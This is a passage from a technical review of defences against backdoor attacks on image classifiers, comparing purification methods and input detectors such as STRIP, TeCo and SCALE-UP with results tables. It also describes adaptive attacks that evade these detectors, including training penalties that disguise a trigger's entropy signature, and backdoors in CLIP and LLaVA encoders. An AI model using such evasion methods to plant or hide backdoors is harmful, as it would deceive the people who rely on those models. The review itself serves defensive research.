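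The second stage deals with overlays. Li, Zhu and colleagues blend random patterns into clean images at strengths of 10% to 40% and train a network to recover the pattern, whereas restoration networks usually learn to recover the picture. For a clean image, the correct output is blank. BDFirewall subtracts the network's output from the incoming image, which should remove an overlay and leave a clean image almost unchanged.

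The third stage is the light diffusion purification described above, for WaNet and other faint triggers.

On CIFAR-10, BDFirewall reduced average attack success across eleven attacks from 97.5% to 2.5%, with a recovered accuracy of 82.4%. Clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 87.7%. Separate tests confirmed that the first two stages work against different attacks. The first stage alone reduced the success rate of BadNets to 0.9% but left SIG at 99.9%, while the second alone reduced SIG to 14.9% but left BadNets at 94.9%. Each stage slightly alters every image, so using all three reduces accuracy. The model correctly classified 90.7% of the BadNets images after the first stage alone, compared with 84.7% after all three.

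The order of the stages also matters, so combined defences need to be tested together. When Li, Zhu and colleagues ran the diffusion stage first, the success rate of BadNets rose from 2.4% to between 25% and 28%. The diffusion model had softened the edges that the segmentation network needs to find the patch.

BDFirewall needs clean images similar to those the classifier handles. Training its networks on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, lowered clean and recovered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 5 percentage points each. The average attack success rate rose by only 1.1 points, but the rate for SIG rose from 2.0% to 8.4%. Many of the test triggers also resemble the artificial triggers used in training, so BDFirewall may perform worse on unfamiliar kinds of trigger. For example, the Hello Kitty overlay used in testing had a strength of 20%, in the middle of the training range.

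BDFirewall also cannot remove a trigger that is a natural feature of the image. It failed against an attack in which the backdoored model assigned every green car to the attacker's class. Green is a normal colour for a car, so there was no foreign pattern to find. Diffusion purification would face the same difficulty, since a good image generator can produce green cars.

### SemPurify: describing the picture before restoring it

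SemPurify, by Yu and colleagues, uses a description of the image to help the generator restore the right content. The Recognize Anything Model first lists what the image shows. SemPurify then blurs the image, and Stable Diffusion restores it using the blurred picture, the list of words, and a set of numbers from inside the Recognize Anything Model that captures finer visual features.

The tagging model has never learned the attacker's rule, so the trigger should have little effect on it. In one example, a patch made the backdoored classifier label a church as a dog, but the tagging model still returned words such as "church", "tower" and "sky", and none related to dogs. The defender has to trust both the tagging model and the generator, since an attacker could also plant a backdoor in either.

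Yu and colleagues compared SemPurify with other defences against five attacks: a standard BadNets patch, a version trained to withstand physical changes, two overlays and WaNet. Imagenette is a set of larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The table gives average clean accuracy, recovered accuracy and attack success as percentages.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
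| None | 89.4 / 10.1 / 99.9 | 98.1 / 5.9 / 99.8 | 86.2 / 18.8 / 89.9 |
| BDMAE | 88.3 / 45.9 / 40.3 | 97.3 / 65.7 / 26.2 | 80.7 / 44.8 / 35.7 |
| ZIP | 75.7 / 71.7 / 2.7 | 81.3 / 75.3 / 6.8 | 81.3 / 78.8 / 6.6 |
| SampDetox | 78.1 / 74.5 / 0.9 | 51.9 / 47.0 / 5.3 | 85.7 / 59.1 / 29.4 |
| SemPurify | 86.3 / 85.0 / 1.2 | 90.8 / 85.8 / 2.4 | 83.7 / 82.6 / 3.2 |

SemPurify had the highest recovered accuracy on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it blocked attacks about as well as SampDetox, but the classifier recognised 85.0% of the triggered images after SemPurify, compared with 74.5% after SampDetox. SemPurify took about half a second per Imagenette photograph on a powerful graphics card and needed almost 6 gigabytes of the card's memory.

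SampDetox's clean accuracy on traffic signs was 51.9% in Yu and colleagues' tests, compared with 87.5% in Miah and Bi's and about 95% in its own paper. Yu and colleagues let no defence use clean images from the task, so SampDetox's diffusion model had probably not been trained on traffic signs. If so, the result resembles that of the earlier test in which a general model purified faces.

Yu and colleagues also tried each kind of description separately on Imagenette. When the generator received only words, attack success fell below 0.4% for BadNets, WaNet and both overlays, but recovered accuracy was just 60% to 71%. A word like "church" leaves many details to the generator, which removes the trigger but can also change the object enough for the classifier to misclassify it. Adding the finer visual features raised recovered accuracy to 77% to 83%, but also raised attack success to as much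 as 6.1%.

The method also worked on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Against the BadCLIP attack, it reduced attack success from 98.3% to 0.2% on a set of 101 object categories and from 99.3% to 3.2% on photographs of pets. ShrinkPad, a simpler defence, reduced attack success to 0.9% on the object categories with almost the same recovered accuracy, but only to 47.9% on the pets.

Yu and colleagues used small patches, measuring 2×2 pixels on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and 9×9 pixels on the 256×256-pixel photographs. Like ZIP, SemPurify first blurs the image and then uses the blurred version to guide the restoration. A patch as large as Miah and Bi's could survive that blur and reappear in the restored image, even if it is missing from the text description.

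## Can a model's reaction to perturbation expose a triggered image?

NEO, BDMAE and Lite-BD treat a change of class as a sign that they have disabled a trigger. A defender can also treat an unchanged prediction as a possible sign of a trigger, if the image was altered in a way that should have changed the prediction. Detectors that work this way test the model on altered copies of an image and reject the image, rather than repair it, if the model's reaction is suspicious.

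### How STRIP measures stability

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known detector of this kind. A BadNets trigger works on almost any image, so it should also work on a blend of two images when only one carries it. STRIP blends the incoming image with N random clean images, one at a time, and runs the model on each blend. Blending a photograph of a dog with one of a ship normally produces a low-confidence prediction. If the dog photograph carries a trigger, the model should still predict the target class with high confidence.

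STRIP measures the model's indecision as entropy. For one blend, this is

H = −Σ yᵢ·log₂ yᵢ

where yᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and reaches its maximum, log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 for ten classes, when all classes are equally likely. STRIP averages the entropy over the N blends and rejects the image if the average is too low.

Here is an invented example with three blends and "horse" as the target class:

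| Blended with | Clean dog | Entropy | Dog with trigger | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 50% dog, 50% ship | 1.00 | 99% horse, 1% dog | 0.08 |
| Frog | 70% frog, 30% dog | 0.88 | 98% horse, 2% frog | 0.14 |
| Truck | 90% truck, 10% dog | 0.47 | 100% horse | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.78 | | 0.07 |

To set the threshold, the defender measures the entropy of clean images, fits a normal distribution and chooses what share of clean images to reject. On one of Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Rejecting the lowest 1% put the threshold at 0.28, so STRIP would accept the clean dog and reject the triggered one.

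The formula measures how uncertain each prediction is, not whether the class changes from one blend to the next. If a model confidently returned a different class for every blend, the average would be close to 0 and STRIP would reject the image. The method therefore depends on the model being uncertain about blends.

STRIP works without the model's weights, but it needs a supply of clean images and the probability of every class, which some online services do not provide. With ten blends, the check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

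### Error rates in the original tests

Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images on each model, using 100 blends per image. The table shows how many triggered images STRIP accepted at a threshold that rejected 1% of clean images.

| Images | Trigger | Mean entropy, clean images | Threshold | Triggered images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Corner square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
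| MNIST | Heart, as large as the image | 0.189 | 0.024 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pattern | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Small pattern | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

The STRIP paper states that this setting always kept the share of accepted triggered images below 1%, but it reports 1.85% for the MNIST square. MNIST has the smallest margin for error because the model is fairly certain even about blends of clean digits, which pushes the threshold close to 0. With a deeper network, STRIP detected every image with the square.

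STRIP withstood both a large trigger and a faint one. It made no errors on a Hello Kitty overlay at 30% strength. With a CIFAR-10 trigger at 10% strength, it accepted 0.1% of triggered images and rejected 0.5% of clean ones.

### Triggers that do not survive blending

Later tests with more varied triggers gave much worse results. Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MISA*, trained 376 backdoored models with static triggers, including patches at several positions, scattered pixels, noise, photo filters and smooth patterns. They ran STRIP at its suggested 1% setting. The standard deviations measure how much the share of triggered images that STRIP caught varied between models.

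| Images | Triggered images caught | Standard deviation | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 49.8% | 33.0 | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 71.9% | 36.1 | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 24.1 | 3.0% |
| Traffic signs | 26.2% | 37.4 | 0.0% |

STRIP rejected almost no clean traffic signs, so a higher threshold might have caught more of the triggered ones. But on some models the entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. This happened with triggers that were photo filters, scattered pixels or patches over the main object. Some of these patches even gave triggered images higher entropy than clean ones.

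Blending two pictures can itself disable a trigger. In one example, the second picture was white where the first had its trigger, so their sum was too bright there for the trigger to show. The model then returned the class of the second picture.

Do and colleagues found that STRIP missed more than 90% of images from the input-aware and WaNet attacks, even when set to reject 10% of clean images. Blending probably disrupts both triggers, because WaNet's depends on how the image's own pixels are warped, and each input-aware trigger works only on the image it was made for.

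Gao and colleagues acknowledged a similar weakness with triggers that work only on certain classes. They trained a CIFAR-10 model whose trigger succeeded on 98.2% of images from seven chosen classes but on fewer than 20% of ships and trucks. Clean and triggered images still differed in entropy, but a defender would need examples of triggered images to use the difference.

### Attacks that equalise entropy

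An attacker who expects STRIP can train the model to be uncertain about blends that contain the trigger. Gao and colleagues tested this attack on their own defence. They blended each of 600 triggered training images with ten clean ones, gave every blend a random label and added the blends to the training data. The trigger still worked on 99.95% of unblended images, and the entropies of clean and triggered images became similar.

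They replied that a defender could still notice the attack, because the training had also changed how the model reacted to blends of clean images. The entropy of clean images was always above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32, whereas it averaged 1.11 for an ordinary backdoored model with the same trigger. The values also no longer followed a normal distribution. A defender who measured clean images to set the threshold would see that something was wrong with the model, though not which images carried a trigger.

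Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, designed an attack that avoids this giveaway. The attacker first records the mean μ₀ and spread σ₀ of the entropy in the original model. While planting the backdoor, they add two penalties to the training loss:

R₁ = (μ − μ₀)²/μ₀ and R₂ = (σ − σ₀)²/σ₀

Here μ and σ are the mean and spread for the current batch of blended images. The penalties grow whenever the entropy drifts from its original distribution. On MNIST, clean and triggered images ended up with almost identical entropies, and both matched those of the original model, so the defender sees nothing abnormal in the clean images either.

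The disguise reduced clean accuracy from 99.1% to 97.4% and attack success from 99.97% to 95.2%. The attack also requires more access than poisoning training data, because the attacker must control the loss. Costales and colleagues assumed an intruder who overwrites the weights of a model already running on the victim's computer, but a dishonest training service could add the same penalties. They tested the disguise only on MNIST, where clean entropy is already low.

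### TeCo: uneven resistance to damage

A trigger that survives one kind of damage may fail under another, as in the earlier examples of blur and JPEG compression. In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues used this unevenness to build a detector called TeCo. They observed that backdoored models tolerate most kinds of damage about equally well on clean images, but that their tolerance varies greatly with the kind of damage on triggered images.

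TeCo applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, at severities from 1 to 5. For each corruption, it records the first severity at which the predicted class changes, or 6 if the class never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers, and TeCo rejects images with a high score.

Suppose a defender uses only five corruptions. A clean image changes class at severities 3, 4, 3, 4 and 3, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.5. A triggered image keeps its class at every severity of three corruptions, each recorded as 6, but changes class at severities 1 and 2 under the other two. Its standard deviation is about 2.2, so a threshold of 1 separates the two images.

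By this rule, a trigger that survived every corruption at every severity would score 0 and pass as clean, although STRIP would treat that stability as a strong sign of a backdoor.

TeCo needs only the predicted class, not probabilities or clean images. But it may need up to 76 predictions per image, one for the original and one for each of up to 75 corrupted copies.

### SCALE-UP: multiplying the pixel values

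*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed a test that needs less computation and also uses only the predicted class. It makes five copies of the image, multiplying the pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 respectively and capping them at white. The score is the share of copies that keep the original class, and a high score is suspicious.

A pixel at 20% brightness rises to 60% in the first copy and becomes white in the second. Most of a photograph soon washes out, and the model usually changes its prediction. A patch of pure black and white pixels does not change, because black stays black when multiplied and white cannot get brighter.

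This does not explain why the test also works on warps and faint noise. Guo and colleagues offered a proof that scaled triggered images keep the target class, but the proof replaces the network with a much simpler mathematical model and assumes nearly as many poisoned training images as clean ones. Their experiments are better evidence. With only 0.4% of the training images poisoned, SCALE-UP still reliably detected the BadNets images on which the attack succeeded.

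Clean images from some classes keep their predicted label under scaling more often than those from others, which causes false alarms. A defender with some clean images from each class can correct for this, though the correction made little difference in the tests. Running the scaled copies together made prediction only about 5% slower.

### Results for the two detectors

Both groups measured performance as AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random triggered image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for a patch, a warp and the sample-specific attack that hides a string in the image.

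| Detector | Tested by | BadNets | WaNet | Hidden string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Guo and colleagues | 0.989 | 0.475 | 0.498 |
| SCALE-UP | Guo and colleagues | 0.971 | 0.918 | 0.945 |
| STRIP | Liu and colleagues | 0.790 | 0.395 | 0.364 |
| TeCo | Liu and colleagues | 0.911 | 0.915 | 0.868 |

STRIP was no better than guessing on the two subtler triggers. A value well below 0.5 means that triggered images tended to have higher entropy than clean ones, the reverse of what STRIP assumes. SCALE-UP performed worst against a universal adversarial perturbation, scoring 0.816 on CIFAR-10 and 0.763 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

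AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a defender has to choose one. TeCo's AUROC averaged 0.943 across all of Liu and colleagues' tests, yet with a fixed threshold of 1 it classified only about 79% of images correctly. For a convolutional network on Tiny ImageNet, the average AUROC was 0.969 and the accuracy just 65%. TeCo can rank images well in that setting, but a defender without examples does not know which threshold to use.

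Both detectors also become less effective when the attacker trains against them. Guo and colleagues trained a BadNets model to give brightened triggered images their true class, and SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.467. However, a little random noise was then enough to stop the trigger from working. Liu and colleagues penalised a model for reacting differently to damage on clean and triggered images. For the hidden-string attack on CIFAR-10, this cut TeCo's AUROC to 0.591, while clean accuracy fell only from 92.7% to 89.8% and attack success from 97.2% to 91.7%. With the same penalty, TeCo's AUROC stayed above 0.91 on traffic signs and CIFAR-100.

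An attack that alters the network's architecture may evade SCALE-UP without such training. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports very similar scores for clean and triggered versions of the same images, but the test used only 20 images.

### Detectors from 2026

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) protects image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers (an embedding) for other programs to use. It divides the picture into 256 squares and hides more and more of them in random order. The embedding of a clean picture changes gradually, while that of a triggered picture barely changes at first, then jumps once the hidden squares disable the trigger. BackdoorIDS groups the embeddings by similarity and rejects the picture if they form more than one group.

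The method caught between 82.8% and 97.0% of triggered images in tests of four attacks, one of them on two different encoders. It did best against an attack on LLaVA that used a faint trigger covering the whole image. It needs the embeddings but no clean images for reference. It also rejected 17% to 28% of clean images.

In these tests, 5% of the images carried a trigger. Against an attack on CLIP, BackdoorIDS caught 95.8% of triggered images and rejected 25.8% of clean ones. Out of 1,000 images, it would therefore reject about 48 of the 50 with a trigger and 245 of the 950 without, so about five out of six rejected images would be clean.

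*DetectViT* (2026) achieved near-perfect detection of three patch attacks on vision transformers without perturbing the image. It compares the attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which image regions influence one another. This requires access to the network's internals but is much faster than testing many altered copies, which took other detectors up to 4.29 seconds per image.

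### What happens to a rejected image

None of these detectors identifies the true class of an image it rejects. Guo and colleagues noted that SCALE-UP neither repairs the model nor reveals the trigger. A user who still needs the class must have a person classify the image, use another model or try to purify the image.

Rejection can still be the better choice when purification fails. Huang and colleagues compared the two on the CLIP attack, counting every rejected clean picture as an error. With BackdoorIDS, which rejects suspect images, the attack succeeded on 4.1% of images, and clean accuracy fell to 46.9% from 61.4% without a defence. Purification with SampDetox kept clean accuracy slightly higher, at 49.3%, but the attack still succeeded on 46.6% of images.

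Do and colleagues trained a network to filter triggers out of images and tested two ways of using it. They either classified the filtered image or compared its class with that of the original and rejected the image if the two differed. When they enlarged a patch trigger to 23 pixels on 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images, one version of the filter left too little of the object to recognise, and recovered accuracy was 78 percentage points below the original clean accuracy. When used for rejection, the same filter missed only 6.8% of the triggered images but rejected 14.1% of the clean ones. Training it required labelled clean images and access to the classifier's internals.

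## How much accuracy do these defences cost?

A detector wrongly rejects some clean images. Purification keeps every image but changes it, so the classifier misclassifies some clean images it would otherwise have got right. The size of this loss depends on the strength of the transformation and on how the classifier was trained. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how many images carry a trigger and how much harm each one does.

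### Why stronger transformations cost more

A defender who does not know the trigger has to alter every part of the image that might contain it. The trigger may still work after a mild change, but a severe change also damages the features that identify the object.

Chen and colleagues, who developed REFINE, tested two defences at increasing strengths on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger. They increased the padding in ShrinkPad and the share of the image that BDMAE hides. With both defences, attack success and clean accuracy fell as the strength rose. Stronger transformations also moved the features that the network computes before it outputs a class further from their original values, for both triggered and clean images. Miah and Bi found that shrinking images more in Lite-BD reduced both attack success and recovered accuracy, so they recommend an intermediate setting.

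Making a transformation stronger helps only if it damages the trigger faster than the image content. Li and colleagues, who devised ShrinkPad, also tried adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images. With standard deviations of 5, 10, 15 and 20 brightness levels, clean accuracy on ResNet-34 was 91.2%, 79.8%, 58.1% and 36.4%, compared with 94.1% without noise. The noise did not weaken the BadNets attack, which succeeded on every image at all four settings.

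The right strength also differs between triggers, which is why SampDetox uses two noise levels. *ODPure* (2026) describes the problem as worse for object detectors. A detector needs sharp edges and textures to place a box around each object, and a fixed strength that disables the trigger is likely to destroy them.

### Three defences against seven attacks

Chen and colleagues compared ShrinkPad, BDMAE and ZIP with REFINE on CIFAR-10 and 50 ImageNet classes, using ResNet-18. The attacks included BadNets, a Hello Kitty overlay at 10% strength, WaNet, the label-consistent attack, PhysicalBA, BATT and Adaptive-Patch. PhysicalBA is a patch attack whose training images include randomly transformed copies. BATT's trigger is a rotation of the whole image. Adaptive-Patch makes triggered and clean images harder to tell apart by their internal features.

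Each cell gives the CIFAR-10 result, then the ImageNet result, in per cent. The last row shows clean accuracy averaged over the seven models, and all other rows show attack success.

| Attack | No defence | ShrinkPad | BDMAE | ZIP | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 / 99.6 | 13.4 / 2.7 | 3.2 / 3.5 | 19.1 / 11.4 | 0.8 / 1.8 |
| Blended | 100 / 98.9 | 5.9 / 24.5 | 84.8 / 96.1 | 3.7 / 93.0 | 1.7 / 1.1 |
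| WaNet | 100 / 98.8 | 34.8 / 40.1 | 99.9 / 94.8 | 7.6 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 1.4 |
| PhysicalBA | 100 / 99.8 | 13.7 / 56.7 | 3.8 / 9.0 | 25.2 / 17.6 | 1.7 / 2.0 |
| BATT | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 98.9 / 98.6 | 1.2 / 2.7 |
| Label-consistent | 96.0 / 81.0 | 9.6 / 0.9 | 4.6 / 10.7 | 90.1 / 77.0 | 0.8 / 0 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.2 / 93.2 | 9.3 / 6.4 | 10.3 / 69.4 | 78.5 / 94.6 | 0.8 / 1.5 |
| Clean accuracy | 91.9 / 67.5 | 85.6 / 63.8 | 90.0 / 55.5 | 81.4 / 61.1 | 90.5 / 66.5 |

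Strengthening a defence generally improves protection but lowers clean accuracy. However, a defence that lowers accuracy more than another does not necessarily protect better. On CIFAR-10, ZIP reduced clean accuracy the most of the four defences, by about 10.5 points, yet it also had the highest average attack success rate, 46.2%. ShrinkPad reduced clean accuracy by 6.3 points and had an average attack success rate of 26.7%.

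The ranking of the defences also depends on the dataset. BDMAE lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on CIFAR-10 but by about 12 on ImageNet. *Mask and Restore* reports similar losses on large photographs.

### Why results for ShrinkPad differ so much

Published estimates of the accuracy lost with ShrinkPad range from about 3 percentage points to more than 85. The table shows clean accuracy for BadNets models, in per cent.

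| Tested by | Images | Network | No defence | ShrinkPad | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 2.7 |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 91.9 | 87.6 | 4.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 91.2 | 84.5 | 6.7 |
| Miah and Bi | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.0 | 69.9 | 25.1 |
| Yu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 88.4 | 58.0 | 30.4 |
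| Yu and colleagues | Traffic signs | ResNet-34 | 98.3 | 41.8 | 56.5 |
| Miah and Bi | Traffic signs | VGG-11 | 94.7 | 9.1 | 85.6 |

The choice of network cannot explain all of this, because two groups used ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and measured losses of 2.7 and 30.4 points. Different amounts of shrinking could explain some of it. Li and colleagues shrank the images by 4 pixels for these results. The example code in THUYimingLi's *BackdoorBox*, an open-source toolbox of backdoor attacks and defences, also uses 4 pixels of padding for 32×32 images. Yu and colleagues based part of their set-up on this toolbox, so they may have used the same amount. Miah and Bi do not state how much they shrank their images.

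Differences in training are a more likely explanation for Yu and colleagues' figures. Li and colleagues added a 4-pixel border to their training images and cropped them back to 32×32 at random positions. Their networks were therefore trained on off-centre objects with a strip of border along the edge, much like the images ShrinkPad produces. A network trained only on centred, full-size objects is more likely to misclassify these images.

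Results from one of Yu and colleagues' models support this explanation. After ShrinkPad, their PhysicalBA model still classified 91.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 58% to 60% for the models from the other four attacks. All five had the same design, but PhysicalBA trains on transformed images. That training also taught the network to recognise transformed triggers, and the attack still succeeded on 91.1% of images. Results were similar on Imagenette but not on traffic signs, where the PhysicalBA model's clean accuracy fell to 43.9%. ShrinkPad also blocked the trigger there, so the training may not have included suitable transformations.

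Miah and Bi's CIFAR-10 result is harder to explain this way. Their accuracy of 95.0% without a defence suggests that they did vary the training images, so they may have shrunk the test images further than Li and colleagues did.

Miah and Bi's classifier correctly identified only 9.1% of clean traffic signs, which is close to total failure. By comparison, a model in Yu and colleagues' tests that assigned every triggered sign to the target class was right 5.7% of the time, because that share of the signs belonged to the class. The cause of Miah and Bi's low accuracy could be heavy shrinking, training without shifted signs, or a difference in format between the padded images and the training images.

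A published clean accuracy is a poor guide to how much ShrinkPad will reduce accuracy on another classifier. Users with labelled images can measure the loss directly. Without labels, they can run the classifier on trusted images before and after the transformation and calculate the share of predictions that change, which is the most that accuracy on those images can fall.

### How REFINE works

Chen and colleagues concluded that a transformation must meet two conflicting requirements as long as the classifier's outputs keep their meanings. It must change the image enough to disable the trigger, but the same classifier must still be able to recognise the object. REFINE relaxes the second requirement by changing what the outputs mean.

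It has three parts:

1. A U-Net, a network that takes an image and produces another of the same size, transforms the incoming image.
2. The backdoored classifier, with its weights unchanged, classifies the new image.
3. A fixed table converts the classifier's answer into the final class. The defender draws the table at random, making sure that no class keeps its own name.

Suppose there are three classes, and the table converts "dog" to cat, "ship" to dog and "cat" to ship. For the system to classify a photograph of a cat correctly, the U-Net must turn it into an image that the classifier labels "dog". That image need not look like a dog, or anything recognisable, to a person. The technique comes from model reprogramming, which adapts a trained network to a new task by changing its inputs and reinterpreting its outputs.

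The defender trains only the U-Net, using unlabelled clean images. The original classifier's prediction for each untransformed image serves as its label. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L = L_ce + λ·L_sup

The first, cross-entropy, is low when the complete system gives that label a high probability. For one image, it is −log p, where p is that probability. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and 0.1 gives about 2.3.

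The second, supervised contrastive loss, makes transformed images of the same class resemble one another and differ from those of other classes. For an image i and another image j with the same label, it is

−log [exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₐ exp(sᵢₐ/τ)]

Here s is the similarity of two transformed images, measured by their dot product, τ is a constant, and the sum covers every other image in the batch. REFINE averages this over all images that share i's label, then adds up the results for the batch. For example, if τ = 0.1 and the batch has only two other images, one of the same class with similarity 0.9 to image i and one of a different class with similarity 0.1, the loss for image i is about 0.0003. If the similarities are swapped, it is about 8.

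Values of the weight λ from 0.2 to 1 all gave a clean accuracy of about 91% and an attack success rate below 1.3% for BadNets on CIFAR-10.

### REFINE's results and data needs

REFINE kept attack success below 3% throughout the comparison. Clean accuracy fell by less than 3 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it improved for only three of the seven models, although Chen and colleagues write that it improved on that dataset. For the PhysicalBA model, clean accuracy fell from 71.6% to 67.1%.

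REFINE improved accuracy more on other networks. On a vision transformer backdoored with BadNets, it raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from only 67.0% to 76.0%. Chen and colleagues attribute such gains to the depth that the U-Net adds. The U-Net itself learns to separate the classes, so REFINE is partly an additional classifier, which gives it an advantage in comparisons with untrained methods such as ShrinkPad.

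This training requires a lot of data. The table shows the results for a BadNets model that had a clean accuracy of 92.3% on CIFAR-10 without a defence.

| Share of CIFAR-10 images used | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91.2% | 0.9% |
| 80% | 90.2% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 89.5% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 87.8% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 83.9% | 2.2% |

With a fifth of the images, the loss in clean accuracy rose from about 1 point to more than 8. Using images from a somewhat different source had a smaller effect. When Chen and colleagues trained the U-Net on CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes, clean accuracy fell by 2.8 points and attack success was 1.4%.

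Training REFINE's U-Net normally requires the classifier's weights to calculate how a change in the image affects the output. For black-box use, Chen and colleagues first trained a substitute network to reproduce the original's confidence scores on clean images, then trained the U-Net using the substitute and applied it to the original. Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points, and attack success stayed below 4%.

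The substitute had hardly learned the backdoor for six of the seven attacks. The exception was WaNet, whose warp succeeded on 99.8% of images with the substitute. With a BadNets model, the substitute alone had a clean accuracy of 91.2% and an attack success rate of 1.2%, while REFINE on the original model had 88.2% and 0.4%. A user allowed to build the substitute could therefore use it as the classifier and get 3 points more clean accuracy than with REFINE.

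### What the shuffled classes contribute

Chen and colleagues retrained REFINE without the shuffled classes. Clean accuracy stayed within 1 point of the undefended models, but most of the attacks worked again. BadNets succeeded on 70.8% of images, compared with 0.7% for the full method, and WaNet on 99.5% instead of 0.9%. Only PhysicalBA remained blocked, succeeding on 1.6%. Removing the contrastive loss had less effect, with attack success below 6% and clean accuracy up to 2.3 points lower than with the full method.

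Chen and colleagues take these results as evidence that shuffling lets the U-Net make larger changes, which destroy the trigger. But shuffling also lowers the measured attack success rate without removing triggers. In the three-class example, suppose the target class is "ship". If the trigger survives the U-Net, the classifier still outputs "ship", which the table converts to "dog". A triggered cat image is then misclassified, but it counts as a blocked attack because the final label is not "ship". Recovered accuracy would show how often this happens, but Chen and colleagues did not report it.

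The same limitation affects the adaptive test of REFINE, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and fine-tunes the backdoored model with a U-Net and a shuffled table of their own. This is meant to make REFINE's loss low in advance, so that the defender's training changes little. With REFINE, attack success was still only 1.0% on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% on ImageNet. The defender draws a new table after receiving the model, and ten classes allow 1,334,961 tables in which no class keeps its name, so the attacker is very unlikely to guess the right one.

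This attack also reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.7% to 84.5% before any defence was applied, which a buyer might notice. It was a fairly weak test because the additional loss does not train the model to respond to triggers that have passed through a U-Net. An attacker who trained for that directly might do better.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Chen and colleagues support their argument with a theorem:

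E‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖ ≤ 2α·√K·W₁(μ, μ̃)

Here x is an image and x̃ is its transformed version. F gives the probabilities of the K classes, and E is an average over images. On the right, μ and μ̃ are the distributions of the network's features before and after the transformation. The Wasserstein distance, W₁, is the smallest average distance the features would have to move to turn μ into μ̃. α measures how closely x̃ depends on x.

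The inequality is false as written. It is meant to show that predictions can change only a little if features change only a little. But consider a dataset of one cat picture and one dog picture, and a transformation that swaps them. The set of features stays the same, so W₁ and the whole right-hand side are 0, yet both predictions change. The proof picks out the classes whose probabilities change most, which vary from image to image, and then wrongly treats them as fixed.

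A simpler inequality does hold, if f(x) denotes the class scores from which the network calculates its probabilities:

E‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖ ≤ E‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖

This compares each image with its own transformed version. It is true because softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, never increases the distance between two sets of scores.

Even this version does not prove that protection must reduce accuracy. A transformation has to change the scores of triggered images to disable a trigger, and keep the predictions for clean images to preserve accuracy. Because these are different images, a transformation that erased the trigger and left clean images untouched would do both. The inequality also gives only an upper limit, so a large change in the scores does not guarantee that the predicted class changes.

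The trade-off arises in practice because defenders cannot reliably tell which images, or which parts of them, need changing. When they can, clean accuracy falls only slightly. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, BDMAE cut the success rate of BadNets attacks from 100% to 3.2% and reduced clean accuracy by 1.7 points.

Another approach is to reconstruct the trigger from the model, then train a network to remove it. Chen and colleagues tested one such method, BTI-DBF, on CIFAR-10. It reduced the success rate of BadNets to 5.6% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points, to 89.1%. For the Hello Kitty overlay, the reconstructed trigger looked quite different from the real one, and the attack still succeeded on 61.5% of images.

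DataElixir, a diffusion-based defence, purifies only images it flags as suspicious. In Yu and colleagues' tests on Imagenette, its average clean accuracy was 86.3%, almost the same as without a defence. But it left triggered images unpurified when its check missed them. A faint noise overlay succeeded on 96.7% of images, and average attack success was 34.4%. SemPurify, which processes every image, had slightly lower clean accuracy in the same tests but blocked far more of the attacks.

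### When is the loss worth accepting?

Clean accuracy and recovered accuracy apply to different images, so the overall effect of a defence depends on how common triggers are. Let d be the loss of clean accuracy, r the gain in accuracy on triggered images, and c the cost of an error on a triggered image relative to one on a clean image. If a share p of all images carries a trigger, the defence costs (1 − p)·d and saves p·c·r. The two are equal when

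p = d / (d + c·r)

In Miah and Bi's BadNets test on CIFAR-10, the Real-ESRGAN version of Lite-BD reduced clean accuracy from 95.0% to 86.5%, so d = 0.085. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on every triggered image. With Lite-BD, the classifier recognised 91.1% of them, so r = 0.911. If all errors cost the same, the break-even share is

0.085 / (0.085 + 0.911) ≈ 8.5%

If an error on a triggered image costs 100 times as much, it is

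0.085 / (0.085 + 91.1) ≈ 0.09%

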